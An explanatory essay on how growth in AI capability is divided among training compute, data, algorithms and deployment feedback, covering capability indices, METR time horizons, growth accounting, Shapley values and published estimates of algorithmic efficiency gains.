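# Attributing growth in AI capability to compute, data, algorithms and feedback from deployment

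## What grows, and which inputs are credited

AI systems improve because their developers use more computing power, better data and better algorithms, and because systems already in use help with research, earn money that buys more computing power, and generate data for later training. Attribution means estimating how much each of these causes contributes. In November 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and one of METR's main questions was how much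 of the speed-up came from AI itself.

Growth in AI capability can be attributed to its inputs only if there is a quantity that grows and an agreed way to credit each input for that growth.

### Three measures of capability

Capability here means what an AI system can do, as measured by a stated test or index. The measure closest to the training process is prediction loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, assigning a probability to every candidate. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a fall of one unit means that the model now gives the right token, on geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability it gave before. Some developers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and is roughly the number of equally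 likely tokens the model is choosing among. OpenAI recently released the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a gauge of progress, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*. Loss is easy to measure and precise, provided that models are compared on the same text. But a fall of a tenth of a unit doesn't show whether a model has learned to debug a program.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes nearer to that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. The essay *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* points out that a single benchmark stops being informative once models ace it, while the combined score does not have the same limit. The score is relative because the method compares each model with other language models, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering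 and underperforms at math* (2026) explains.

For a companion index built from mathematics questions, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)),

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j the question's difficulty, a_j the sharpness with which the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero and no natural unit, and somebody has to pin it down. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to make the mathematics index comparable with the ECI. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. They came out about fourteen months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025, which makes a point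 worth roughly three weeks of progress at the pace of that period. It is meaningful to say that a year brought twelve points. It is not meaningful to say that GPT-5 was 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although 150 is 15 per cent more than 130.

METR's own measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and works out the length at which a model's success rate drops to, say, 50 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original set, which ran from 66 snippets of software work that take a person between one and thirty seconds up to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success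 rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for that model of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

Growth in a time horizon is naturally measured in doublings. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every three and a half months grows about tenfold. The essay *metr time horizons now 10x year* calls the tenfold pace twice as fast in logarithmic terms, which means twice as many doublings in a year. This is the sensible reading of "twice as fast" for anything that compounds.

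Both the ECI and the time horizon have been rising faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported strong evidence that each had sped up relative to a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward, using the logarithm of the time horizon. By November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months. However, the highest estimates on that plot are uncertain. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours and warned that this was about as much as it could measure without new tasks. Anthropic repeated the warning in a June 2026 text reposted by 53AI.

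Time-horizon estimates have wide error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but measurement is still difficult, as the title of its update indicates: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

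Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate the length of job that AI can handle in real research, where work is messier and success harder to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives his argument some support. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is far short of a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent success, though OpenAI and METR score success differently. A capability trend describes performance on a particular population of tasks, so an attribution of that trend applies only to the same population.

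### Inputs and effective compute

An input is anything that developers use to produce capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Data is the material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods: the design of the network, the training procedure, and the many small tricks that improve both.

Compute is easy to count in principle, but algorithms are not, so researchers measure algorithms by how much compute they save. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their simplest measure is the training time needed to match the prediction loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a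 year. They add that a fuller measure would also consider what models can do on later tasks and whether the savings depend on the scale of training.

Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, the amount of compute that a developer would have needed to build the same model with the methods of some reference year. Take an invented laboratory that trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026 it spends eight times as many, and its researchers have meanwhile found methods that reach any given level with half the compute. Its effective compute is then

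8 × 10²⁵ × 2 = 1.6 × 10²⁶,

or sixteen times the figure for 2025. Sixteen is four doublings, of which compute supplied three and algorithms one. Analysts like to count in doublings because doublings add up where the factors themselves multiply.

A cleaner training set lets a model reach the same level with less compute, and unless the data is measured separately, that saving is counted as algorithmic efficiency. "Algorithms" in a published breakdown can therefore mean little more than everything except compute. Research labour and experimental compute, which laboratories use for trial runs rather than for the model they release, contribute indirectly by helping to produce better algorithms. Compute can thus be credited twice, once directly and once through the algorithms it helped researchers find.

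### Level, growth and acceleration

Someone who asks what explains AI progress may want to know why today's models are as capable as they are, why models get better each year, or why they have begun to get better faster. An input can fully explain one of these without helping to explain another.

It makes no sense to divide the level of capability into percentage shares for compute, data and algorithms. If any one of them were removed, there would be no model. Each is in this sense responsible for all of the capability, so each would have a share of 100 per cent.

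Growth is easier to attribute because one can compare two dates and see how much each input changed. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress, with more training compute and more spending on data also contributing. When inputs interact, calculating such shares requires a rule for dividing their joint effect. One such rule is the Shapley value, which is an input's contribution averaged over every order in which the inputs could change.

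Acceleration is a change in the growth rate. Suppose that at the invented laboratory, each doubling of effective compute adds 3 points to a capability index. From 2025 to 2026, compute grows eightfold (three doublings) and algorithmic efficiency grows twofold (one doubling). From 2026 to 2027, compute again grows eightfold, but efficiency grows fourfold (two doublings).

| Points gained from | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Change in yearly gain |
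|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Algorithms | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | +3 |

Compute accounts for 75 per cent of the growth in the first year, 60 per cent in the second, and two thirds over both years. It accounts for none of the acceleration, because it added nine points in each year. An input can explain why progress sped up only if it grew faster than before or if the same growth in it had a larger effect.

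The yearly gain could also rise from 12 to 15 points with both inputs growing at their original rates, if each doubling came to count for more, adding 3.75 points instead of 3. Something like this may have happened recently. Epoch AI found that the speed-up in its measures coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Developers changed several things within the same few months, including how much compute models use when answering, so the timing alone does not show which change caused the speed-up.

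Press accounts of the Anthropic assessment can easily blur the distinction between growth and acceleration. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's statement under the label "More compute is not the driver". The label is fair if it refers to the acceleration, but it would not follow for Anthropic's growth, since steady growth in compute could still be supplying a large part of each year's gain, as it does in the table.

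### Drivers and feedback

If algorithms improved faster because AI helped researchers to find them, then "better algorithms" is a correct explanation of the acceleration but omits AI's contribution. A driver is an input whose growth an analysis takes as given rather than explains; economists would call it exogenous. Feedback is the effect of capability on the inputs to later capability, and it can amplify or damp growth. For example, in the simplest model of Cunningham and colleagues, past success in improving algorithms can make the next improvement harder to find.

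Whether an input counts as a driver depends on the scope of the analysis. In a study of a single training run, compute is a driver, because the developer has already secured the chips and nothing the model learns during the run will change their number. In a study of a decade, compute is largely a result, because revenue from earlier models (and investors' hopes of more) paid for the later chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute both ways in one paper. Their baseline model holds training compute fixed, and an extended version lets higher economic output finance more of it.

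A study can reasonably take compute as given or trace it back to revenue, but the same percentage means different things in each case. Suppose two studies both credit compute with half of the growth over some period. The study that takes compute as given attributes that whole half to compute, while the one that traces compute back to revenue attributes some of it to the capability of earlier models, which earned that revenue. Adding a separate share for revenue in the second study would count the same growth twice.

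Three amplifying loops recur in this literature, one of which runs through research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding which experiments to run. It reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. To the extent that this help speeds up the search for better algorithms, more capable models lead to still more capable ones. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

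Another feedback loop involves revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because companies that pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful from it. Revenue also pays for the next round of chips, so it is both a sign of capability and a source of it. The remaining loop involves data. People who use a model leave behind requests, corrections and records of what worked, and developers can train later models on some of this material. The two loops overlap because revenue also pays for data that developers collect or commission.

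Whether such a loop causes acceleration depends on loop strength, which is roughly how much further improvement a given improvement produces after one full pass around the loop. The existence of a loop is not enough to show acceleration, since most technologies feed back into their own production somewhere, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that AI has done so for a long time.

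## How growth is divided among inputs

Breakdowns of AI progress borrow heavily from growth accounting, the method economists use to explain the growth of national economies. The economist Robert Solow gave it its standard form in 1957. An analyst picks an output and some measurable inputs, and writes the growth of output as

g_Y = ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + residual,

where each g is a growth rate and each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If an input grows by 4 per cent and its elasticity is 0.3, it contributes 1.2 percentage points of growth. The residual is whatever growth remains after every measured input has had its credit.

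The growth rates come from records, but the elasticities are harder to find, so economists usually infer them from spending. A firm that minimizes its costs shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same return, and each input's share of spending then reflects its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI research, measuring growth in research effort as the average growth of three inputs (researchers, experimental compute, and the inference compute that runs AI models as research assistants), each weighted by its share of research spending. They found no public data on the share that goes to inference. The method also fails if a laboratory can't buy as many chips as it wants at the going price, because its spending then understates how much additional chips would help it.

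### What the residual contains

Solow's model treated the residual as technical change. According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, Solow recognised that technical change might itself depend on what happens in the economy, but his model took the rate of technical change as given. The model therefore counted technology as a source of growth without explaining what caused it to improve.

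The residual may reflect things other than technology. *Total Factor Productivity*, a short history of the concept, calls it a "measure of our ignorance" with ample room for measurement error. According to Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth*, when American employers discriminated less against women and black workers in higher-level jobs, people moved into work that suited them better, which raised output and the residual without any new invention.

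Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in AI the same way, since no one observes it directly. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as conventional, capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so A is C divided by T. Suppose the invented laboratory from the previous section increases its effective compute 32-fold in its second year, or five doublings, and its records show an eightfold rise in training compute, or three doublings. The residual is two doublings, or a fourfold gain in efficiency. If the records were wrong and training compute really grew 16-fold, the residual shrinks to one doubling and the algorithms' share of the growth falls from 40 to 20 per cent, even though the algorithms themselves are the same.

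Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used experimental data to subtract the contribution of compute from total progress. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Each extra year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8.3 per cent. In a second regression, a tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6 per cent, or 4.8 per cent a year at the rate compute was then growing. Merali calls the remaining 3.5 percentage points algorithmic progress, or "the Solow residual of AI production". This remainder also includes users getting better at using the models.

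The subtraction is less reliable than it looks. The compute estimate has a p-value of about 0.31, meaning that an estimate at least this large would turn up by chance in roughly three experiments out of ten even if compute had no effect. The compute regression also leaves out the models' release dates. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the regression may attribute to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms. Merali also reports the headline split inconsistently, as 58 per cent in the discussion (4.8 out of 8.3) but 56 per cent in the abstract.

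### Sums and products

Even without measurement error, the arithmetic poses a difficulty. Suppose effective compute is 1 at the start of the invented laboratory's second year, using the original records. Training compute multiplies it by 8 and better algorithms multiply it by 4, so it ends the year at 32.

On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, compute contributed three of the five doublings (60 per cent) and algorithms contributed two (40 per cent). This is growth accounting with both elasticities equal to one, and the two shares account for all of the growth.

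In absolute units, the gain is 31. If only compute had grown, effective compute would have risen from 1 to 8, a gain of 7. If only the algorithms had improved, it would have risen from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. That accounts for 10 of the 31. The other 21 is the interaction, the part of the gain that exists only because both inputs grew, since the better algorithms also made better use of the additional compute. The algebra is

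(1 + 7)(1 + 3) − 1 = 7 + 3 + 7 × 3.

An analyst who introduces the inputs one at a time credits the joint gain of 21 to whichever input comes second. If compute comes first, it gets 7 and algorithms get 24, so compute's share is 23 per cent. If algorithms come first, they get 3 and compute gets 28, so compute's share is 90 per cent.

Another approach is to ask how much of the gain the laboratory would have lost if one input had not grown. Without growth in compute, it would have ended the year at 4, losing 28 of the 31, or 90 per cent of the gain. Without better algorithms, it would have ended at 8, losing 24, or 77 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the losses add up to 52, or 168 per cent of the gain, because each includes the 21 that came from the interaction. Counting that 21 twice accounts for the extra 68 per cent.

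Real interactions can be larger still. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of software for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, between about 2001 and 2020. Hardware became 20 times faster and the algorithms 9 times faster, so the software ran 180 times faster overall, a gain of 179 times the original speed. Hardware alone would have added 19 and algorithms alone 8. The remaining 152, or 85 per cent of the gain, came from their interaction.

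Whether the interaction between compute and algorithms matters or is an artefact of the scale depends on how the benefit being measured grows with effective compute. If every doubling adds three points to a capability index, as at the invented laboratory, the index has no interaction and 60/40 is the natural split. If some benefit grows in proportion to effective compute, the large positive interaction is as real as the rest of that benefit. Prediction loss behaves more like the index. The fit by Ho and colleagues implies that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the twentieth root of compute. At that rate, the laboratory's loss would drop by 9.9 per cent from compute alone, 6.7 per cent from algorithms alone and 15.9 per cent from both. The interaction is slightly negative because each improvement leaves less loss for the other to remove, so the separate effects add up to slightly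 more than the total.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging each input's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, compute adds 7 when it comes first and 28 when it comes second, an average of 17.5. Algorithms add 3 when they come first and 24 when they come second, an average of 13.5. Compute therefore accounts for 56 per cent of the total gain of 31, and algorithms for 44 per cent.

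For the general definition, let N be the set of n inputs. For any subset S, let v(S) be the gain when the inputs in S take their later values and the others keep their earlier ones. Input i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds when it joins the inputs in S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before it.

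Four axioms single out this rule:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole gain.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that would add the same amount to every combination of the others receive the same share.
- **Null player:** an input that never adds anything receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** if the gain is a weighted sum of separate gains, each input's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in them.

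The case of two inputs shows why no other rule works. The 31 consists of 7 that appears whenever compute grows, 3 that appears whenever algorithms improve, and 21 that appears only when both happen. By linearity, each part can be divided separately. Algorithms add nothing to the 7, so compute receives all of it, and for the same reason algorithms receive all of the 3. The two inputs are interchangeable in producing the 21, so by symmetry each receives 10.5.

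In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the Shapley value to divide progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms. This method averages each input's contribution over the six possible orders of adding the three inputs. They first measured progress as the gain in accuracy, then repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The choice between these scales made little difference in their case, changing no input's share by more than about two and a half percentage points.

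Applying the Shapley value directly to effective compute over a long period would largely hide differences in how much each input grew. Ho and colleagues estimate by rough extrapolation that between 2014 and 2023 training compute for language models grew about a million-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 22,000-fold. Effective compute is the product of the two, and nearly all of its absolute gain comes from their interaction. The Shapley value divides that interaction equally, so each input would get almost exactly half the credit, even if algorithmic efficiency had grown only a thousandfold. With logarithms, that smaller gain in efficiency would raise compute's share from 58 to 67 per cent.

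A more basic objection is that dividing credit fairly does not establish what caused the growth. The axioms describe a reasonable division, but no experiment at the laboratory could show whether splitting the 21 equally was right. An experiment could show what happens when compute stays flat, and in the example the laboratory would lose 90 per cent of its gain. The Shapley share of 56 per cent does not predict that result or the effect of any other single change.

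One defence of the Shapley value is that it deals with the interaction between inputs openly. Any rule whose shares add up to 100 per cent must either assign the interaction to the inputs or remove it. Changing the inputs in sequence assigns all of it to whichever input comes last, and taking logarithms removes it by changing the scale. To compute a Shapley value, an analyst has to work out the gain for every combination of inputs and then divide the interaction by a stated rule. This defence seems right about the calculation but less so about the published result, because a reader who sees only "56 per cent" cannot tell that two thirds of the gain was joint. It would be more useful to report the gain from each input alone (7 and 3) and the joint gain (21).

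### From a scaling law to shares

Historical data do not include all of these combinations. For example, nobody trained a language model of 2012 design with the resources used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Analysts therefore fit an equation to existing models and use it to predict how the missing ones would have performed.

Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and training data:

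L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data.

To account for algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective quantities, N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. If a and b are positive, a later model is treated as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. They fitted this equation to about 230 language models with known size, training data, date and perplexity on standard collections of text. They compared around 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and checking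 how well each variant predicted it. Their preferred variant sets E to zero, because they found that the data determine E poorly and that it barely affects the estimated rate of progress.

Comparing the coefficients then gives the pace of algorithmic progress. In the data term, the fitted exponent on D is 0.040 and the yearly improvement is 0.036, so a year of progress lowers that term as much as multiplying the data by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. The same calculation for model size gives only about 1.06. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two factors multiply to an efficiency gain of about 2.6 times a year. The confidence intervals for both yearly coefficients include zero, but the total is much better established because when one estimate comes out higher, the other tends to come out lower.

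The "algorithms" term in this equation is a time trend. The equation includes the date each model appeared but no information about its algorithms, so it counts anything that improved steadily over the period as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better use of data from better data. The term is a Solow residual with the added assumption that it grows at a constant rate.

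One method treats the progress between two models as the result of four changes: more parameters, more data, more efficient use of parameters and more efficient use of data. The equation predicts perplexity for all 16 combinations of old and new values, and the Shapley value averages each change's effect over the 24 possible orders of making the changes. By this method, more parameters and more data together account for 81 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, compared with 58 per cent for compute in the logarithmic split, which covers a slightly different period.

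These shares depend on predictions for models that nobody has built, including some that nobody could build. Erdil and Besiroglu note that their equation gives a prediction even for a network given far more images than its compute could process. The effects of algorithms and scale are also hard to separate because researchers introduced better algorithms and larger models at the same time, so the data contain few small recent models or large old ones. If some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, the time trend will also include some of the effect of compute.

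### Which question each method fits

For the invented laboratory's year, the methods answer four different questions.

| Question | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| What fraction of the doublings came from this input? | 60% | 40% |
| What fraction of the gain would this input have produced alone? | 23% | 10% |
| What fraction of the gain would have been lost without this input's growth? | 90% | 77% |
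| What is a fair division of the gain, whatever the order? | 56% | 44% |

A forecaster will usually want the logarithmic version because it is easy to extend. If compute is going to double twice next year instead of three times, the forecaster just subtracts one doubling. The 90 per cent figure is more relevant to a government considering a cap on training compute. Even that figure holds only if algorithms would have improved just as fast with compute frozen, which is doubtful if researchers need compute to find better ones. The Shapley shares suit a historian who wants one table that adds up and doesn't depend on an arbitrary ordering of the inputs.

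Some questions about algorithms can be answered without working out their share of growth. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between measuring algorithmic progress as the fall in compute needed for a given capability and measuring it as the rise in capability for a given amount of compute. The first measure helps to estimate how soon smaller developers will be able to afford a capability, but the rate of decline depends on the capability. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of image recognition, the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy halves about every eight months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halves in less than a month, because older methods would have needed enormous amounts of compute to reach that accuracy.

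The four rows also don't show where a laboratory should spend its next dollar. Suppose the three doublings from compute cost $600 million and the two from algorithms cost $100 million. Compute produced more of the growth, but each of its doublings cost $200 million, compared with $50 million for each algorithmic doubling. On average, algorithmic research was the better buy. Whether it still is depends on the cost of the next doubling, which may be much higher if researchers have already found the easy improvements.

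## Estimates of what compute and algorithms contributed

Some of the earliest estimates come from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 well-known image classifiers and measured how much compute they needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. But AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by then, which makes algorithms look less important. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted an equation to published results instead of choosing a target. They extended an existing collection of 124 classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and found that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

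In their Shapley calculation, algorithms account for 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement, compute for 30 to 55 per cent, and larger sets of training images for the rest. These ranges are the spread of results across different pairs of networks, not margins of error. Algorithms produced 71 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a later network that learned from the same number of images, but only 25 per cent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which had much more compute and many more images. The usual summary, that compute and algorithms were about equally important, is an average over early years when algorithms mattered more and later years when compute did.

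Erdil and Besiroglu had little data for fitting the equation. When they fitted it to resampled versions of their data, about one sample in twenty gave unrealistic values for the effect of more images, so they added assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero. They also assumed that algorithms improved at a steady pace, because they had too few networks from each year to test this.

### Language models up to 2023

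Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. Using their preferred equation, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten variants that predicted best together gave an estimate of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues credit compute and data with 60 to 95 per cent of the gains and algorithms with 5 to 40 per cent, depending on which two models are compared. Algorithms account for 41 per cent of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to a better recurrent design of 2016, but for only 5 per cent of the improvement from an early transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) in 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. The share fell because compute grew even faster than algorithms improved.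 When Ho and colleagues let the pace of algorithmic progress differ before and after various cut-off years, they found it was faster in the later period each time, though usually only slightly.

They also estimated the transformer's contribution by giving it a separate term in the equation. Switching to it was equivalent to using about seven times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 46), or to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training text, was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress.

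The headline rate is less certain than it first appeared. A later review in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose author co-wrote the original paper, uses updated data and gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which means a halving time between two months and about twenty. The review also acknowledges a more serious problem. The equation includes a model's date but not its developer, so it assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given time. Whitfill, a critic of the paper, has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. The assumption is certainly wrong to some degree, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in performance between models to the company that made them.

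### Time saved by professionals

Perplexity has no obvious economic value, which is one reason to consider Merali's experiment. Consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier contract. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant to a model or to an unaided control group. Participants earned $15 for a passing submission and double that for a high grade from experienced members of their profession, so they had a reason to work quickly and well.

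Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly saving in time to compute. The other 44 per cent is a residual that includes "user learning" as well as better algorithms. For instance, people may have learned how to phrase requests for recent chatbots but not for those of 2022.

Random assignment should have spread experienced users evenly across the models, so general skill with AI can't explain why newer models saved more time, at least if people used all the models over the same period. The yearly saving also barely changed when Merali controlled for familiarity with AI. So users' learning probably accounts for little of the 44 per cent. It would account for more in an ordinary workplace, where people get better at using AI as the models improve.

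The date assigned to the control group may matter more. To estimate yearly progress, Merali dates each model by its release and assigns the control group to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Unless the regression separates the effect of having any model from the effect of having a newer one, some of the first effect would count as progress over time and inflate the residual.

The split also applies only to speed, because the quality of people's work did not grow with better models, which left no growth to attribute. Their work scored around 4.35 on a seven-point scale whichever model they used. Models working alone on analytical tasks did improve, by about half a point for a tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6.

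### How fast training becomes more efficient

More recent studies usually report an annual rate of growth in algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, derives one from a general capability score built the same way as the ECI. They fitted the score to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Then they needed to know how much capability additional compute buys when nothing else changes. For that they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the leading models of all developers, the part of the score that compute does not explain rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

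e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, so algorithms (in the broad sense that includes better data) supplied a little over half of the growth. However, the 0.168 comes from just 12 models, and because it is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it greatly alter the estimated annual gain from algorithms. The first Llama family alone implies a fivefold annual gain, Llama 2 a fourfold one and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50. Algorithms' share of the growth could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths, which is too wide a range to be a useful attribution. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* credits compute with 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of leading models on MMLU-Pro, a single test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

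The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The paper uses a simpler method and models from 2023 to 2025. It sets a series of thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given threshold falls 16-fold each year. An average that gives more weight to the thresholds the author trusted most implies a 57-fold fall, rounded up to 60 in the title.

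The individual lines range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall in compute a year. The steepest is for a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, and a tenfold improvement in algorithms within that week is implausible. However, the line stays very steep even without Grok 3, and leaving out both Grok 3 and the largest Llama model lowers the weighted average only to 44-fold a year. Errors in the compute figures, most of which are outside estimates, also bias the results. Since the method always picks the model with the lowest compute, a figure that is too low is likely to set the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out.

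One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable because its results vary so widely, but the commenter's own forecast was close to the author's. For the year to September 2026, the author expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall 20-fold, and the commenter expected it to fall about 13-fold.

Other estimates are based on judgement. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, in a passage quoted in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The review in Epoch AI's newsletter settles on tenfold, but its author adds that this guess might change from day to day.

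| Source | Annual gain | Stated range | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5× | 1.4–8× | Accuracy of image classifiers |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated) | Pretraining of language models only, judged by perplexity, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei, quoted by Byrnes | about 4× | none | Better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware; a guess |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pretraining, judged by many benchmarks, for the most capable models |
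| Epoch AI's review | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including post-training; a judgement |
| MIRI | 16× or 60× | 2–200×, around a best guess of 20× | Catch-up: matching a capability that an earlier model already had |

### Why the rates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large quantities of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason through problems. Much recent progress has come from this later stage, so an estimate that includes it should be higher. Epoch AI's review puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks.

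Estimates also differ in whether they measure progress at the frontier or catch-up. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve through better algorithms if compute grew at a given rate. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the large one. The same review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT for 3 per cent of its training compute, but could not have come first because it learned from BERT. A government worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to small developers needs the catch-up rate, but that rate is the wrong one for attributing growth at the frontier.

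Data and statistical choices account for the rest, and their effect is easiest to see where the definitions match. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also applies the catch-up method to its own data and gets a median of about tenfold, compared with its main estimate of sixfold. MIRI got 16-fold with a different index and set of models. Using the weighted average then raised that figure to 57-fold. Each of these steps is within the margins of error. The last is by far the largest, and it comes only from averaging the same lines differently, with no new information about the models.

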